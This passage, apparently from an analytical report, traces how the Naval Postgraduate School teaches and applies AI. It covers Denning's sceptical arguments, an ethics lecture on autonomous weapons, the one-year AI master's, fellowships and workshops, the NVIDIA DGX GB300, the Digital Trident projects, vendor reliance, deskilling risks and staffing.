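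That first version appeared in *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (2019), an essay by Denning and Lewis in *American Scientist*. It had a level for "creative AI", machines that are creative without human partners, and they wrote that no working machine had reached it. By 2024 they had removed that level and added generative AI at a lower level, describing its creativity as controversial.

### The argument against hype

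The sceptical case in Denning's lectures and essays has four main premises:

1. AI researchers have repeatedly promised more than they could deliver.
2. Today's machines can learn complex human tasks, but none of them is intelligent.
3. People readily attribute human qualities to machines, and so trust them too much.
4. Learning machines fail in ways that are hard to predict. A small change to an image can produce a wildly wrong answer, and the network cannot explain how it reached it.

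Denning concludes that military users should judge a machine by what it can do and the mistakes it makes, and keep it out of critical work until they know when to trust it.

The first premise is historically accurate. Denning and Lewis date the two collapses in funding to the mid-1970s and the late 1980s. But it has been a poor forecast, since the third AI winter Denning feared in 2020 had not come by late 2026. Past overpromising is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it does not show what a particular machine can do.

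The second premise is the weakest. Denning and Lewis wrote that their scale "shows" that no machine has any intelligence, but they designed it not to depend on a definition of intelligence, so it cannot show whether machines have any. They also acknowledged in American Scientist that no scientific definition exists, and that people tend to stop calling a machine intelligent once they understand how it works. Without a test that a machine could pass, the claim is hard to refute and gives an officer very little information.

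The premise is also hard to defend on any ordinary meaning of "intelligent", given achievements that its own proponents describe. In their 2024 essay, Denning and Lewis note that DeepMind's AlphaFold program predicted how proteins fold so well that its originator received a Nobel Prize that year. They also call the answers large language models can give "astonishingly competent". Most people would call a person with either ability intelligent. None of this shows that machines are conscious or have feelings, capacities that Denning also places at level 7.

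Neil Rowe has taught AI at NPS since the 1980s. In his lecture for version 4.0 of the course, he divides commentators into "AI conservatives", who fear that AI will do great harm, and "AI liberals", who are confident it will do great good. He notes that conservatives have often said AI could not do things it later did, and that they have not explained how a brain could be fundamentally different from a machine. He also thinks liberals overrate a few successes and ignore the failures, and that both camps neglect problems such as the difficulty of testing AI and its appeal to totalitarian states.

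Denning has since tried to supply the missing explanation in his 2026 book *Turing's Mistake*, summarised in Taylor & Francis' *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*. He argues that much human understanding is tacit, meaning that people cannot put it into words. A violinist, for example, can play beautifully without being able to tell a pupil how. Computers can process only what someone can encode, so Denning thinks this knowledge will stay out of their reach.

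An example from the course's own lecture on neural networks counts against this. Nobody can write down the rules for recognising a face, yet a network can learn to do it from labelled photographs. Machines can therefore acquire at least some skills that people cannot describe. Denning replies that networks form a tacit knowledge of their own, which is alien to ours. If so, that is a reason to expect strange mistakes, but it does not limit what machines can achieve.

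The third and fourth premises, about trust, are much stronger. Denning and Lewis point out that large language models write fluently but are prone to nonsense and fabrication. Fluent errors are easy to miss, so a military commander would have good reason to distrust these models where a mistake could be deadly.

Denning's practical advice therefore does not depend on the claim that machines lack intelligence, since an intelligent machine can be untrustworthy too. Teaching that claim to officers may even do harm. It may keep them from relying too heavily on their own systems, but if it leads them to expect too little of AI, they may be unprepared for how an opponent uses it.

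### The ethics lecture

The philosopher B.J. Strawser, who gives the ethics lecture in version 4.0, starts from an old legal distinction between acts that are wrong in themselves and those that are wrong because a rule forbids them. He asks which kind of wrong, if either, it is for a machine to decide to kill. He tests this with thought experiments about a racist soldier and a sociopathic killer, asking whether their bad motives make the killing wrong even if they attack only legitimate targets. The answer matters for autonomous weapons because a machine may have no moral reasons at all.

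Strawser then takes up three further problems:

- **The responsibility gap.** The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that when an autonomous weapon commits a wrong, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame. The programmer and the commander may not have been able to foresee the act, and punishing a machine makes no sense.
- **Opacity.** People may be unable to understand why the system made its decision, which also makes it harder to work out who was at fault.
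- **A lower threshold for war.** If AI makes fighting easy and cheap, governments may be tempted to start unjust wars more often.

Strawser considers the lower threshold for war the deepest concern and sees no clear ethical solution to it. Better engineering and clearer chains of command could reduce opacity and narrow the responsibility gap, but a more reliable weapon that puts fewer of a country's own troops at risk could make war more tempting. The same concern applies to remotely piloted drones. CRUSER's 2012 robo-ethics event had already included a panel on killing without personal risk.

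### Senior leaders and the separate AI team

NPS also began teaching AI to people who were unlikely to take a year-long certificate. It built a three-day course for senior leaders with Stanford University and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for working with technology companies (Schehl, 2022, *NPS, Partners Develop Executive Course on AI/ML Foundations for Senior Leaders*). About two dozen generals, admirals and senior civilians attended the first course, from June 7 to 9, 2022. Subjects included neural networks, ethics, programme management and classified projects. The school's president, Ann Rondeau, said the aim was for leaders to be able to ask hard questions, not to master the technology. The school's evidence that the course succeeded was praise from people who attended. It planned further courses for November 2022 and February 2023.

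That December the school hosted the Navy's fourth quarterly AI summit with Vaughan, by then the Navy's chief AI officer. More than 160 people took part in person or online. Much of the discussion was about people, including whether the Navy should train sailors to write code and build models or leave that to contractors, as it does with shipbuilding. Major Jack Long, Vaughan's deputy, said in *Artificial Intelligence Summit at NPS Accelerates Critical Capabilities* (Mena-Werth, 2023) that he wanted NPS to become for AI what the Top Gun school is for naval pilots, a place where experienced people return for advanced training.

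By July 2023 the division between AI and robotics was part of the school's organisation. The Naval Innovation Exchange, a new programme that put students and faculty into teams to build prototypes, began with separate teams for AI, intelligent autonomous systems and 3D printing. Mena-Werth (2023), in *Empowering Student Ideas*, described how the first two differed:

- Mathias Kölsch, a computer scientist, led the AI team with money from the Office of Naval Research. Its work was largely about adoption: finding gaps in AI projects, identifying the skills their staff needed, and learning why some projects succeeded.
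- Sean Kragelund, an engineer who had worked with CRUSER, led the autonomy team. One group of its students was planning to test an unmanned boat with a small technology company.

Kölsch and Kragelund expected their teams to share ideas, and the Naval Postgraduate School did not always keep the two subjects separate. Its *Stories Archive*, for example, lists the school's report on the 2022 edition of Harnessing AI under "Unmanned Systems/Robotics".

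## Applied AI as a priority of the whole school

In 2025 NPS began to coordinate its AI work across the campus, increasingly under the name "applied AI". The school uses the term for applying AI to a particular military problem with people who know that problem well. For example, it covers getting an existing language model to help Marines with maintenance paperwork, but not inventing a better model. *NPS Launches New Master's in Artificial Intelligence Focused on Warfighter Needs* (Schehl, 2025) quotes Mathias Kölsch, the computer scientist who had led the Naval Innovation Exchange's AI team, as saying that AI's true value "comes from connecting the technology to an application domain". He thought NPS could teach this quickly because its students already know the domain from their own service.

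The term "applied AI" was also used in Washington, where it headed the Pentagon technology chief's shortened list of critical technology areas, according to DefenseScoop's *Naval Postgraduate School offering new accelerated master's degree program in AI*. It describes a way of using technology rather than a kind of technology, as CISER's earlier term "intelligent systems" did, so it suits a supply office as well as a robotics laboratory.

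### The AI Task Force

NPS launched its AI Task Force in early 2025 under Randy Pugh, who had by then retired from the Marine Corps and become vice provost for warfare studies. Its three lines of effort were education, problem-solving and computing infrastructure. By July 2026, Navy Captain Michael Owen, at first the task force's co-chair, had taken over both the task force and Pugh's post as vice provost.

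The Naval Postgraduate School Foundation's *Accelerating AI at NPS* now lists five lines of effort. Three are much the same as before. The two new ones are collaboration with other naval organisations and support for the priorities of the services and combatant commands, so the task force has taken on more work outside the campus.

The task force's mission includes speeding up the deployment and integration of AI for military use, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *The AI Task Force at NPS*. This is ambitious for a university, because NPS can run courses and build prototypes, but other commands decide whether to buy a system and put it into service.

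### A master's degree in one year

In December 2025 the school announced a one-year Master of Science in Artificial Intelligence (MSAI), with a first cohort due to start in July 2026. NPS already offered a two-year master's in computer science in which students could specialise in AI. The comparison below draws on the school's catalogue and its description of the new degree (Naval Postgraduate School, 2025).

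| | One-year AI degree | Two-year computer science degree |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
| Courses | 21 | 36 |
| Minimum graduate-level work | 32 quarter hours | 40 quarter hours |
| Usual entry requirement | A computing degree, above-average mathematics grades and a course in AI | No previous computer science needed |

Applicants with another technical degree can enter the MSAI if they document experience in programming, mathematics and computer systems, though they may need an extra refresher quarter. The school's course plan has 21 courses or thesis slots, but four are refresher courses that the 2026 cohort was to skip. The remaining 17 are spread over four quarters, about the same pace as the two-year degree. The MSAI is shorter mainly because its students should arrive with the foundations that the longer degree teaches.

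All students take four core courses, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Super Intelligence* catalogue page. These cover deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), running AI "on the edge" (on devices in the field rather than in a data centre), "Trustworthy and Responsible" AI, and adversarial and secure machine learning. Other courses include computer vision, language systems and robotics. Graduates should be able to recognise biased data, judge a system's explanations of its answers, and counter an enemy who tampers with its data.

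Schehl reported that students could finish with a thesis, a capstone project or specialised electives, depending on what their sponsoring command needed. The catalogue, however, requires a thesis or a capstone. A thesis suits a student who wants to develop one application of AI. The alternative is two related electives followed by a one-quarter project.

Naval Information Forces, the command responsible for the Navy's information warfare units, sponsored the first cohort as a pilot. The cohort's 20 sailors and Marines were to begin full-time study in the summer, according to *Naval Postgraduate School Unveils AI Master's Degree Program* (Edwards, 2026). They probably did, but the school's list of news stories up to November 10, 2026 has no headline about the start of classes. The command was also identifying jobs in which graduates would teach colleagues about AI and lead its adoption. GovCIO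 Media's *NPS Launches Fast-Track AI Master's to Close Fleet Skills Gap* reports that Owen expected the programme to send officers to the fleet as early as 2027, so it is too early to judge the results.

Following the federal renaming order, the catalogue now calls the degree a Master of Science in Super Intelligence and lists a previous course in "Super Intelligence" as an entry requirement. Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella noted. The degree still teaches the same AI techniques.

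### Fellows, workshops and Odyssey

Most service members will never take a master's degree in AI, so NPS has also tried shorter programs. In August 2025 it began a fellowship with the Marine Corps in which participants kept their jobs. Five fellows split their time over five months between Monterey and their home commands, each building a prototype for a problem at their command. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Marines Pilot Artificial Intelligence Fellowship at NPS* (2025), the fellowship aims to advance AI research and build AI talent in the Marine Corps.

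One fellow, Captain Stephen Steckler, worked for the unit that tests new Marine Corps equipment, including for resistance to cyberattack. Its testers spend much of their time trying well-known attacks. Steckler used language models to automate part of this work and to let testers operate several commercial security tools by typing ordinary requests. The system was designed to run on classified networks with no outside connection.

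The Naval Postgraduate School's *Inaugural USMC-NPS AI Fellowship Advances AI Workforce, Applications* (2026) reports an overall accuracy of 93.3% but does not explain what counted as a correct result. A single overall figure can hide how many of the errors were missed weaknesses, which are usually far worse than false alarms. The fellows presented their work in January 2026, when a second cohort was starting. Colonel Pedro Ortiz, who works with the Marine Corps Software Factory, hoped the factory could eventually turn such prototypes into software for the whole service.

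The task force also took short courses to Navy commands. On February 24 and 25, 2026, it taught a day-long introduction to AI in Philadelphia and Mechanicsburg, Pennsylvania, for staff who manage spare parts and support for ships and aircraft. *Naval Postgraduate School Provides AI Workshop for NAVSUP WSS* (Jones, 2026) describes lessons on how AI works, security and responsible use, followed by practice in writing prompts for current AI tools. One analyst who attended planned to use AI to compile reports and prepare meeting agendas. The command's AI lead hoped the course would ease fears that AI would take people's jobs.

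Some students have built tools without any special programme. Captain Kyle Hicks, a Marine studying computer science, belonged to a team working on a low-cost missile. Its members wrote separate pieces of software and struggled to keep track of one another's progress. Hicks built Odyssey, a project management tool that reads the team's tasks and code, summarises recent work, and reports whether the project is on schedule.

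Language models wrote nearly all of Odyssey's code from Hicks's instructions and screenshots. He had a prototype within days, and a few weeks later he had a version that others at NPS could use. In *AI in Action*, Schehl (2026) quoted him as saying that the programming he had learned at school "wasn't even in the same language as this app". His studies had taught him how to structure the problem and state exactly what he wanted.

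Odyssey is good evidence that one officer can now produce useful software very quickly, but weaker evidence that the software manages projects well, because Schehl did not report how much time it saved or how often its advice was right. For example, Odyssey can report how often each person has changed the code, but a programmer who makes many small changes may achieve less than one who solves a hard problem in a single change.

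### The NVIDIA agreement and the DGX GB300

In December 2024 NPS signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips. Under a CRADA, a federal body and a company share research work and resources. The first project was to be a tool for simulation and mission planning, according to the U.S. Navy. NVIDIA would also provide teaching in AI and access to Omniverse, its software for building "digital twins", or detailed simulations of real objects and places.

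Through the agreement, the school later received a much larger gift, an NVIDIA DGX GB300 computer, which it commissioned on July 22, 2026. Edwards reported that the computer was worth $15 million. It has 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs) and 72 graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at once and handle most of the computation in training and running AI models.

NVIDIA gave the computer to the Naval Postgraduate School Foundation, a private charity that supports the school, and the Foundation transferred it to NPS. The Foundation also paid for installation and building work, and secured donated services from a project manager and a system administrator. NPS manages the machine. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *NVIDIA DGX GB300*, the compute components draw about 135 kilowatts at peak, and the school expects to use 50–80% of that day to day. The school's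 budget or the base's probably covers the electricity, since the computer runs on the existing supply, but neither the school's page nor the Foundation's gives an annual running cost.

Planned uses include weather modelling, cybersecurity, logistics and adapting language models for naval planning. The school also lists training large AI models on operational data. It could train specialised models with the machine's 72 GPUs, but leading companies use tens of thousands to train their most capable general models. Government bodies and companies can use the machine through approved research projects with NPS. Trenton Hancock, the school's chief information officer, expected to have to manage demand carefully at first.

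Seck's *Military's largest supercomputer is now live at Navy base* (2026) called the machine "the Pentagon's most powerful supercomputer". The Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS Launches First NVIDIA DGX GB300 AI Supercomputer in U.S. Military* (2026) made the much narrower claim that it is the first computer of this model in the US military. Nextgov's *Naval Postgraduate School launches AI supercomputer in first for military* (2026) also described it as a first.

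Whether the DGX GB300 is the Pentagon's most powerful computer depends on the precision of the arithmetic. The school gives a top speed of 1,080 petaflops, or just over a quintillion calculations per second, for four-bit numbers, which are imprecise but often good enough for AI models. With eight-bit numbers, the speed falls to 360 petaflops. Weather and engineering simulations often need 64-bit numbers, the usual basis for ranking supercomputers, and the DGX GB300 is very unlikely to beat the large machines the Pentagon has built for that work. It may be the Pentagon's fastest machine for low-precision AI work, but confirming that would require a comparison with the department's other AI systems, including any classified ones, so the school's narrower claim is safer to repeat.

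### The Digital Trident AI Challenge

The Digital Trident AI Challenge gives teams of faculty and students money and technical help to apply AI to military problems. In the first round in August 2025, seven of 38 proposals won a total of $825,000 for a year's work, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication. The average of about $118,000 was similar to CRUSER's grants ten years earlier, though competition was much stronger than it had been for those grants. The money came from the Foundation rather than a Navy sponsor.

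In October 2026 NPS announced nine projects for fiscal year 2027, all concerned with operations in the Pacific. Three of them give an idea of the range:

- Major Dillon Pierce, who leads the missile team for which Hicks built Odyssey, plans to use AI in developing a cheap interceptor, 2.75 inches across, to destroy drones. The aim is a prototype ready to fly, which the Marine Corps could then develop further.
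- Mark Karpenko, Scott Powell and Lieutenant Commander Ivan Barbosa Mejia plan to automate mission planning for drones that stay aloft for long periods. Their software would use machine-learning weather forecasts to choose routes that extend the flight.
- Julia McClenon plans to build a group of AI agents that imitate Chinese decision makers in wargames.

McClenon's project will be harder to evaluate than the interceptor or the route planner, which have fairly clear tests: whether a missile hits its target and whether a drone flies for longer. A language model can produce a convincing Chinese commander who makes decisions no real one would make, and players in a wargame have little chance to notice. Comparing the agents' choices with past Chinese behaviour, or with specialists' judgements, would help.

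These are all aims for work that has just begun. The first seven projects should have finished around August 2026, but the school's news list through early November has no headline about their results as a group.

### Relying on a company that sells the technology

NVIDIA has a commercial interest in officers who know its products. NPS students can use its chips, software and training courses, and some of these students will later advise on what the military buys. The gift may also influence research. The Foundation funded the first Digital Trident projects to make use of the NVIDIA centre on campus, and it offers money for work that needs the new computer's capacity, so good ideas that need little computing power may get less support.

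The school can reasonably reply that it has more than 40 CRADAs with companies, and that its announcement of this one, Naval Postgraduate School (2024), included a notice that the agreement did not endorse NVIDIA or its products. It also got a machine it would have struggled to buy, since $15 million is about 12% of its direct funding for fiscal year 2025. Students need experience with powerful equipment, and much of what they learn about training and testing models would apply to other companies' chips.

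The notice does little about familiarity, though. People tend to choose tools they already know, which can benefit a company without any improper influence. Pugh's praise for Dell, another of the school's suppliers, illustrates a related risk. Pugh told MeriTalk that Dell's staff "know the questions – and often the answers – before we've even asked". That is helpful in an installer, but a buyer also needs people who can question the supplier's answers. NPS could reduce the risk cheaply by having students compare rival systems, including a much smaller one.

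### Speed, depth and judgement

The school's programmes promise to save time, both in educating officers and in the work they do afterwards. Augier and Porchia, in *AI in Military Education* (November 2026), warned about what people may lose when AI does their thinking for them. They drew on research in medicine and other fields to distinguish several kinds of harm:

- **Cognitive offloading** is handing mental effort to AI, so that a person thinks and learns less.
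- **Never-skilling** is failing to develop an essential skill because AI always did the task.
- **Mis-skilling** is learning to do something wrongly because AI reinforced the mistake.
- **Deskilling** is losing a skill that a person once had.

An officer who always asks AI for a plan, for example, may get too little practice at weighing uncertain information and then lack judgement when the AI is wrong or unavailable. Augier and Porchia still argued that teachers should bring AI into the classroom, in ways that require students to think actively. Much of their evidence comes from civilian students and professionals, so the size of the effect on officers is uncertain, but there is no obvious reason officers would be immune.

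The MSAI has some protection against these harms. Its students must already know computer science, and they all study how AI fails and how enemies can attack it. But a year may not give them enough time to recover if their research goes wrong. Major Nickolas Mohr, who graduated from the two-year degree in September 2025, set out to use machine learning to tell whether simulated cyberattacks had succeeded. Real records were scarce, so he had to learn how to generate artificial ones, some with language models.

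Mohr now works for a Marine logistics group, where he is developing a tool to show commanders whether a unit has the people and equipment for a planned operation. In the Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS Marine Corps Grad Delivers AI-Driven Decision Advantage to 2nd MLG* (2026), he credits the thesis with teaching him to frame problems so that he could solve them. A one-quarter capstone leaves much less time for that kind of learning.

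The risk is probably greater in the short workshops, because a day is enough to learn how to get a fluent report from a chatbot but hardly enough to learn when to doubt it. This matters little for meeting agendas, but it would matter a great deal if the same habits spread to estimates of which spare parts a ship needs before it sails.

Faster military decisions create a similar tension. At the computer's commissioning, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US Pacific Command, told students that the military's advantage would come from leaders who could use technology to "decide and act faster" while exercising judgement. Faster analysis can give a commander more time to think, but only if the commander does not use all the time saved to act sooner.

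### Staffing

NPS also needs enough experienced teachers to make applied AI a priority across the school. Peter Denning and Jeffrey Kline retired in 2026. The NPS *Leadership* page lists an acting provost, in post since November 2025, and acting chairs in two departments. The computer science department, which runs the MSAI, has a permanent chair.

A Pentagon order raised a further worry about recruitment. *Hegseth halts tenure appointments for civilian faculty at military academies* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that on September 29, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the military departments to stop appointing civilian faculty to tenured posts at the service academies. The order probably does not cover NPS. It applies to the "Military Service Academies", which normally means the undergraduate colleges that train new officers, such as the Naval Academy, while NPS teaches people who are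 already officers. A similar order for the military's graduate schools would be a serious problem for NPS, which has to compete with technology companies for people who can teach AI.
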